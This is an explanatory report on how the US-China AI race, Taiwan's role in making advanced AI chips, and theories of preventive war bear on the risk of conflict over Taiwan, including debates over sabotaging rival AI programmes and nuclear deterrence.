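# AI competition between the United States and China and the risk of war over Taiwan

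## Taiwan, AI chips and the contest between the United States and China

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people, roughly 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the closest point. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory but has never governed it. Plants in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including most of those that train and run leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States and China build nearly all of the strongest models, and many analysts argue that their contest for the lead in AI makes a war over Taiwan more likely.

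### Taiwan's disputed status

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the defeated Nationalist government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, while the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. For decades each claimed to be the government of all China. Taiwan has since become a democracy with its own army, currency and passports, though only about a dozen states formally recognise it. Chinese leaders say they would prefer to bring the island under their rule peacefully, but a 2005 law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out.

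The United States had a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan from the 1950s. When Washington recognised the People's Republic on 1 January 1979, it gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed a year later. It "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which remains the legal basis of the relationship. Under the Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with arms for its own defence and maintains the capacity to resist force against the island. The Act treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means, including embargoes, as a matter of "grave concern", but it does not commit the United States to fight.

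Successive presidents have deliberately left open whether the United States would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Beijing has to plan for possible American intervention, while Taipei cannot count on it if a declaration of independence leads to war. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2021 that Beijing would see a clear American commitment as deeply destabilising and that such a commitment might encourage Taiwan towards independence.

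In practice, American policy has not always been ambiguous. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to waters near Taiwan during a crisis in 1996. President Joe Biden said in October 2021, and twice more in 2022, that American forces would defend the island, and the White House then insisted that policy had not changed. Policy seemed to shift the other way after President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in May 2026, and an American diplomat had to confirm that long-standing assurances to Taiwan still held, according to *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026).

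### From an American design to a data centre

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, comes mainly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips but owns no chip plants. It sends its designs, for processors with many billions of transistors, to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs).

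In TSMC's plants, machines print the layout onto round silicon wafers, one layer on top of another. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print with it. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps over about three months before TSMC cuts it into separate processors.

A processor alone is of little use for AI because large models require it to read huge quantities of data from memory, and ordinary connections are too slow. TSMC solves this with advanced packaging, which places the processor silicon and stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea, side by side on a thin base of dense wiring to form one working AI chip. A current Nvidia design joins two large pieces of processor silicon to eight memory stacks. Packaging has at times limited the supply of AI chips more than wafer fabrication has.

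Taiwanese manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers, both in Taiwan and in factories abroad. Finally, operators wire tens of thousands of chips together in a data centre, which may be in Texas or Virginia.

Taiwan therefore does most of the printing, most of the packaging and a good part of the server building, while the design, the printing machines and the memory come largely from elsewhere. TSMC has also begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, showed that the dependence on Taiwan extends well beyond TSMC. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, and AMD's competing system relies on at least five Taiwanese companies for packaging and assembly. OpenAI also turned to TSMC for the first chip of its own.

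Chinese developers have a harder time buying these products. American export controls, government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or technology abroad, keep them from buying Nvidia's best chips. They use weaker or smuggled foreign chips and, increasingly, Chinese ones. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it trained without any Nvidia hardware (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

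### How far apart the models are in late 2026

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones conflict. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, a testing centre inside the US government, ran DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released as a preview in April 2026, on nine benchmarks and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tests. CAISI's nine included two with questions that developers could not have seen in advance.

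Some figures from the autumn suggest a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that top Chinese models scored only about 3 percent below their American rivals after a DeepSeek release in September. The estimate was 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the lag was two to three months. But these percentages depend heavily on the tests used. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent. A small difference in score also does not necessarily mean a short lag, since the last few points can take months to gain.

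Rankings also go out of date quickly. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one widely used index. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by more on difficult practical tasks than its ranking suggested. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target through any of them, while the best American models did so through 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of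 ten attempts.

The most recent estimate is less favourable to China than the October ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Most of this evidence fits a lag of three to nine months for the best released Chinese models. The lag is probably shorter on general public tests and longer on hard tasks with many steps. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the gap between each country's strongest systems could differ.

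### What "leading in AI" can mean

The American lead over China is far larger in total compute than in model quality, where it is a few months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, Parrack estimates that the American lab's advantage makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once, so even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could put something like nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

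A country could instead lead in adoption, the spread of AI through ordinary firms and public services. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes American strategy as a bet on the strongest models, and Chinese strategy as leaning towards cheap, "good enough" models in wide use at home and abroad. There are some signs that the Chinese strategy is working. China Daily reported that a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models, in the 30 days to early October. However, usage on one marketplace is weak evidence of how much work AI does inside Chinese or American companies.

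Military use of AI is harder to compare, because both armed forces keep much of it secret and a good model does not by itself give an army good sensors, weapons or training. Civilian progress can still affect the military balance with little warning. JPMorganChase gives the example of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose ability to find software flaws is useful for defence and attack.

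How much Taiwan matters depends on what "leading" in AI means. A country that wants the most compute needs a steady supply of the newest chips, while one that wants cheap models in every factory can get further with older chips.

### Invasion, blockade and limited coercion

"War over Taiwan" can mean actions of very different scale. In an invasion, Chinese forces would strike Taiwan's defences, cross the strait and try to occupy the island. This is the hardest operation to carry out and to call off once it has begun, and fighting on the island would put the chip plants in immediate danger.

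In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from Taiwan, by force if necessary. International law treats a blockade as an act of war, even if no troops land. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so the chip plants could lose electricity without being damaged.

Limited coercion is pressure short of either. It includes military drills, cyberattacks, damage to undersea cables, the seizure of a small outlying island, and coast guard inspections that turn back some ships, which analysts often call a quarantine. China already does some of this. *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026) reported that drills and political pressure continued around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

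One action can lead to another, for instance if a ship refuses inspection and the coast guard opens fire. Anyone who claims that AI makes war more likely should therefore specify which action they mean. They should also separate the chance that China acts from the chance that the United States fights back, since a war between the two countries requires both decisions.

### The argument in steps

In its most common form the argument runs as follows.

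1. AI may shift power between states greatly. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to most economically valuable work instead. Beyond AGI lies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field. A state that had either one well before its rival might gain a large advantage in weapons, intelligence and economic growth.
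2. The lead in AI depends on compute.
3. Compute depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages most advanced AI chips.
4. So the United States and China each have more to gain or lose in Taiwan than they had before.
5. So war over Taiwan is more likely.

The first step in the argument is a forecast that AI will shift the balance of power. If AI spreads through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and both countries have models of similar quality, that shift may be too slow or too small to support the later steps.

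The second step is only loosely true. Chinese developers have about a ninth of the American total compute, but their best model is less than a year behind, so compute only loosely determines how models rank. This is partly because China borrows from the American effort. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) lists smuggled chips, distillation and espionage among the American sources of Chinese capability. The second step does hold almost by definition for total compute, and so for the number of AI systems a country can run.

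The United States and China are not in the same position, although steps three and four treat them as if they were. American companies rely on Taiwan openly and heavily. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators, by contrast, are considering a rule that would stop domestic firms from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Its analysis concludes that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, whose claim to the island long predates that race. If that is right, AI may have more effect on whether the United States decides to fight than on whether China decides to attack.

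The move from step four to step five also needs support. Higher stakes can make an attack more tempting, but they also make a war more damaging for everyone. This second effect is the basis for the "silicon shield", the hope that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island.

Even if all five steps hold, they do not settle how fast anyone should develop AI. The case for speeding up American development also needs the premise that a larger American lead would deter Beijing more than it would alarm it. The case for slowing down needs a different premise, for instance that slower progress would make the shift in power less abrupt or leave time to build chip plants elsewhere. It must also address the possibility that China catches up in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the present gap is a poor guide to whether China would catch up, and that analysts should instead estimate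 the gap that would exist if American companies slowed. Parrack thinks the United States could accept frontier research below its maximum speed, because its advantage in compute would remain. Anyone making either recommendation must also weigh the risk of war against the other dangers of AI, above all that its developers lose control of it.

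## How an expected shift in power can lead to war

The argument that AI makes war more likely starts from a forecast that AI will shift power between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces worry about such shifts back to the Greek historian Thucydides. The usual reasoning is that a state that expects to be weaker later would rather fight now. But war harms both sides, and this reasoning does not explain why they would fight instead of making a deal.

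### Why war is a puzzle

If two states can roughly predict how a war between them would end, they could agree on something close to that outcome in advance and avoid the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) examined why states sometimes fight instead.

He used the example of two sides bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so many deals are possible, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

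More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that the war would do A and B as much harm as losing shares a and b of whatever they are disputing. Both states then prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting. The more harm a war would do, the wider this range is. The range exists even when one state is much weaker, because a weak state that accepts a poor deal still avoids the harm of a war it would probably lose. Fearon assumes that the states can divide the stakes and that neither enjoys gambling on war for its own sake.

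An explanation of war therefore has to include why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred. Showing that a state could gain from war, or that no world government would stop it, is not enough on its own.

### What can prevent a deal

One obstacle is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and willingness to fight. If both sides in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They cannot resolve this disagreement simply by talking, because each gains from seeming stronger than it is, and revealing a war plan may ruin the plan. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power very differently.

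But better information does not always bring peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. In 1938, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became convinced that he wanted more than they were willing to give.

Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Powell goes further, arguing that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery. If the odds matched those of a war, both would be better off because they would avoid the destruction. The problem is that the loser could refuse the result and fight anyway. Sovereignty over Taiwan may look indivisible too, but the island's unsettled status has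 worked as an intermediate arrangement for decades.

The loser's refusal is an example of the third obstacle, the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. Fearon argues that this can happen when striking first brings a large advantage, or when the disputed territory is itself a source of power. For example, in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Another cause, a shift in power over time, matters most for the AI argument. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise once it is strong.

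In Fearon's account, a declining state can go to war because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. He gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the world's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power.

A commitment problem differs from a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A security dilemma usually depends on doubt about motives, as when a state sees its rival arming and cannot tell whether the purpose is defence. It can explain an arms race, but Fearon argues that it does not by itself explain why the two sides fail to reach a settlement. A commitment problem can arise even when each side understands the other perfectly. Reassurance about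 present intentions therefore helps more with a security dilemma than with a commitment problem, although a state may face both.

### How large and how fast

In Powell's general condition for this kind of war, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total stakes after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting.

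The condition becomes simpler if both states care almost as much about the future as about the present. The declining state is then sure to prefer war if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, the rising state's chance of victory has to jump by more than 25 percentage points to meet this condition. If war would destroy half of the stakes, even a jump from 0 to 100 percent would not be enough.

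The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. When power shifts slowly, the declining state loses little by waiting one more period, and the rising state can compensate it from what both save by not fighting. If the same shift happens all at once, the rising state may be unable to compensate the declining state even by handing over everything at stake today.

Powell also describes another way war can start. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by paying for large armed forces every year. If it expects this to cost more than fighting to remove the threat, it may choose war even though deterrence works.

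### A worked example

A two-period example shows how these factors combine. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

A prize worth 1 is at stake in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with a lower probability, p2. Fighting a war lowers its payoff by c. An attack now stops the shift with probability q, for instance by destroying the plants that the rival's growing strength depends on.

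If there is peace, the most that the rising state can offer now is the whole of the present prize, which is worth 1. In the second period it will be strong, and it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting. Call that amount v. It equals p2 − c, or zero if fighting would not be worth the cost. So:

- Peace pays at most 1 + v, where v = max(p2 − c, 0).
- Attack pays p1 + q·p1 + (1 − q)·v − c.

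The first term in the payoff from attacking is p1, the declining state's expected share of the present prize. In the second period, the state expects p1 again if the attack has stopped the shift in power, but only v if it has not.

| Illustrative case | p1 | p2 | c | q | Attack pays | Peace pays at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack that is sure to work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
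| Cheap attack that will probably fail | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Costly attack that is sure to work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Smaller shift | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In each of the top three rows, the declining state faces a fall in its chance of victory from 60 percent to 10 percent, but it gains by attacking only in the first. A large feared shift makes an attack worthwhile only if the attack is likely enough to stop the shift and its cost is low enough. With the other numbers as in the first row, the attack must have a better than 83 percent chance of stopping the shift. If the attack is certain to stop the shift, its cost must be less than 0.2.

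The declining state must also be fairly strong today to gain from attacking. In this example, it never gains if its chance of winning now is even or worse, however poor its later prospects. This result depends on the example having only two periods. A state that expects the dispute to last for decades has more to gain from stopping the shift, and may attack even with a lower chance of winning.

The value of q is what historical and theoretical accounts most often take for granted. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If a war leaves the rival with its scientists, its industry and a new grievance, the shift may still happen a few years later.

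### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

The example so far assumes that both states know power will shift, but in reality the declining state has to guess. Suppose that in the first row of the table the shift is only a possibility, and that without it the declining state could secure 0.5 in the second period (a 60 percent chance of victory, minus the cost of 0.1). If the shift has an even chance of happening, peace can give the declining state up to 1.25, which is more than the 1.1 it would get from attacking. It would have to be more than 80 percent sure of the shift before it attacked.

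Uncertainty can also cause wars. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish building its new strength before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up. For example, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by citing weapons programmes that inspectors could not find afterwards.

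*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models how the decision to attack develops over time. One state works on a nuclear weapon while a rival follows its progress through imperfect intelligence. Because an attack would bring losses and the programme may stall by itself, the rival waits until the bomb seems close. Sometimes it waits too long, and the first state gets the bomb sooner than the rival expected. At other times the rival attacks a programme that was further from success than it had thought.

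The history of nuclear proliferation broadly fits this argument. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in the Chicago Policy Review, gives the main figures from Bas and Coe's study of 219 cases. Preventive attacks followed in about 6 percent of cases when a state was estimated to be less than four years from a nuclear weapon, compared with 1.9 percent when it was further away. States were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the weapon seemed near, though even then they rarely attacked.

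Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. A state that can see that its rival's programme is at an early stage feels safe leaving it alone, which gives the rival time to advance. This complicates Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that perfect transparency keeps the peace, because monitoring that is good but not perfect may make war less likely while making a successful weapons programme more likely.

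### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are probably the best available test of the theory, because they could bring a large and sudden shift in power, and an attack can try to prevent that shift directly. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes. Many of the targets were officially peaceful programmes under international inspection, which fits the idea that attackers do not wait for proof.

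Two Israeli attacks resemble the first row of the table. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France, and in 2007 they destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Each reactor was a single visible building that was central to the country's nuclear programme. Iraq was busy fighting Iran, and Syria chose not to retaliate.

The Osirak raid is a weaker example of success than it first appears. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite several works that question whether the raid achieved its aim, including "The Osirak Fallacy". Iraq then pursued a nuclear weapon in secret and on a larger scale, until the Gulf War and years of inspections ended the effort. Israel lost little in the attack, but the attack's true q may have been well below 1.

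Some governments have considered preventive strikes and decided against them. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and the Clinton administration negotiated instead. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites, when China already had a few nuclear weapons, but didn't attack them.

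Statistical evidence suggests that the likely harm to the attacker is less decisive than these cases imply. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines all known instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It finds that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation reliably deterred attacks. Whether the attacker believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways mattered more. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites although Iran could fire missiles back, which it did.

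The finding is only a limited problem for the theory. In the worked example, the decision to attack depends on the cost of war relative to the loss that the attack would prevent, and a government that expects disaster will accept a high cost. But the finding does mean that nobody should count on cost alone to prevent an attack. The evidence is also incomplete, because some governments may never have started a nuclear programme for fear of an attack, and those cases of successful deterrence are hard to count.

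### The American debate over China's bomb

The best documented case of restraint involves the United States and China. Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait. By the early 1960s, American officials expected a Chinese nuclear test within a few years. According to one adviser, President John F. Kennedy thought the test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

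*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration did more than discuss preventive action against China's nuclear programme, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later described the discussions as mere talk. Senior officials began planning for possible air attacks on the nuclear sites. The administration also sought help from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who refused. After a senior general from Taiwan visited Washington in September 1963, officials at the CIA and the Pentagon turned towards covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

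The argument for attacking then weakened on almost every point that matters in the worked example. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He expected the United States to remain so much stronger that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not end the basic military imbalance, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In the example's terms, the shift in power was much smaller than Kennedy had feared.

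An attack also looked unlikely to solve the problem for good. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a June 1964 memorandum in which Johnson warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme and that China could rebuild it. He later warned of lasting political damage as well.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, but they remained open to acting with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was still unresponsive, and Johnson was campaigning for election. China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October.

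The test also showed how poor American intelligence had been. Analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A strike planned around plutonium production could have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

It is hard to say which consideration decided the matter, because a smaller threat, doubtful success, high political costs, Soviet refusal and the election all weighed against using force in the autumn of 1964. But the case does show that a government can badly overestimate a coming shift in power. Kennedy's administration was exploring the use of force before anyone had thoroughly analysed what a Chinese bomb would change. If it had acted on its first impression, it would have risked a war to prevent a Chinese bomb that the United States then lived with for decades.

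### Does decline cause major wars?

AI might shift power across a whole economy and its armed forces, whereas a nuclear programme is a narrow target. The closest theory for such a broad shift comes from *The Origins of Major War* (2000), by the American political scientist Dale Copeland. He argues that the states that start major wars, or knowingly risk them, are typically dominant military powers that fear deep and unavoidable decline. His central case is Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe but expected Russia to overtake it.

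In Copeland's theory, whether a declining state attacks also depends on the number of great powers. When there are several, only a state with a clear military lead can risk attacking, because it may have to fight many opponents. When there are just two, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. The two-power case would apply to the United States and China if they now count as the only great powers.

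Some historians have held a similar view. Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

The main objection to Copeland's theory is that decline is common and major war is rare. The doctoral dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* notes that states often rise and fall without going to war. Britain did not fight the United States when American industry overtook its own, and the Soviet Union's decline in the 1980s ended in withdrawal from eastern Europe. Copeland can reply that the decline has to be severe and that leaders must see no better way to stop it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because it is difficult to know beforehand how severe leaders will think their country's decline is.

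Even the outbreak of war in 1914 does not fully support Copeland's claim about fear of decline. German leaders did fear Russia's growth, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He concludes that fear of decline probably made Germany much more willing to risk war when combined with other causes, such as misjudging the other side's resolve. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that fear of decline can turn a crisis into a war but rarely causes one alone.

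It is also unclear which of the two rivals is the declining power. If American companies reached AGI far ahead of their Chinese competitors, China would face a sudden loss of power. Analysts who think Beijing's chance to take Taiwan is slipping away also see China as the declining power, but for reasons other than AGI. But if the United States reached AGI first and then saw China catching up, it would fear losing its monopoly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, stress the danger that the trailing state will attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war over AGI unlikely in either case, but think a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

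## Would either country attack to stop the other's AI programme?

A government would have most reason to attack a rival's AI programme if it expected the programme to give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. Some writers see the danger of such an attack as a reason not to race for superintelligence, while others think the threat of attack could keep the race under control.

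### Why a superintelligence project might invite attack

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. Katzke and Futerman say racing makes sense only if both assumptions are true. They do not defend either one, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect Chinese and Russian leaders to reason in the same way.

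Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it improved military capability very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no lead is decisive while the other side can still destroy cities in retaliation. But a project that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent threatens China's survival, which gives Beijing a reason to strike the data centres and chip plants behind it before it succeeds. Statements by American AI leaders could add to the alarm. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

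An all-out Chinese attack would defeat its own purpose, because American nuclear retaliation would be as bad as the outcome China wanted to prevent. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might instead attack on a smaller scale, using cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be betting that the United States also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. It would need only to remove the American lead in AI, not to end American AI development.

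They allow for three exceptions. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret (unlikely, given its size), or the rival might believe it could still win the race. The third fits late 2026 fairly well. China's best released models trail American ones by only months, so Beijing has good reason to keep building. By the same logic, a much larger American lead would make an attack more tempting.

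The weak point in the argument is its reliance on a limited attack, which would have to do enough damage to end the United States' lead without provoking an American president into a wider war. American companies spread their computing over many large sites, which also serve ordinary businesses. Destroying enough of these sites to end that lead would probably look to American leaders like the start of a general war.

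The argument also applies less well to AGI than to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain power from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not that state built AGI first. An attack on the leading developer would then achieve less.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack as a deterrent, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and so would not make one. Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical destruction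 of data centres.

The developers of a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else, so rivals would have a motive to act in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy and believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the idea some formal support. In its game-theory model of the race, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, a stable outcome that neither side can improve on by changing only its own strategy. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. But the model shows only what follows if countries can sabotage each other without unacceptable consequences, and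 critics of MAIM doubt that they can.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats to destroy a rival's AI programme lack credibility. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets inside the other without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

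Progress is also hard to observe. Satellites can find a data centre, but from above it looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act, because there is no obvious threshold. One commonly suggested threshold is the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating cycle. Yet Rendall and colleagues say that the early stages of this have arguably begun, since AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies. Neither country has treated that as a reason to attack.

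Mazarr also objects that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack, so the threat may encourage states to hurry. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would make a first strike the standard response to an ambiguous event. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

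These objections are in tension. If attacks are impractical, MAIM is an empty threat and is unlikely to keep both sides ready to strike at short notice. Both objections can hold only if leaders overestimate what an attack would achieve, or if some forms of attack are much easier than others.

Covert sabotage is probably one of the easier forms of attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, but a saboteur may only need to delay it. A delay of a few months could erase the American lead in AI, which may be no longer than that. Iraq, by contrast, still had years to pursue a bomb by other means after it lost a reactor in 1981. A secret operation to damage a training run is therefore easier to imagine than an open attack on data centres, and less likely to start a war, though the victim might discover it and retaliate.

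### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

The most alarming arguments for racing, and for attacking, assume that AI could overcome a nuclear arsenal. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts a burst of new military technology that could include impenetrable missile defences. It also predicts that robot factories will drive an industrial boom, in which the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and the country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner argues that a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike" advances.

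Fearon, a theorist of bargaining and war, disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 percent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI-driven economic boom in a rival country would not make a nuclear-armed state safer to invade.

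A state with AGI could escape this vulnerability only with a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and even a superintelligent planner would lack the test data to estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys. A cyberattack would probably disable the opponent's command systems only for a while, and states can isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

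Even if an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each outcome were independent of the others, its chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 percent.

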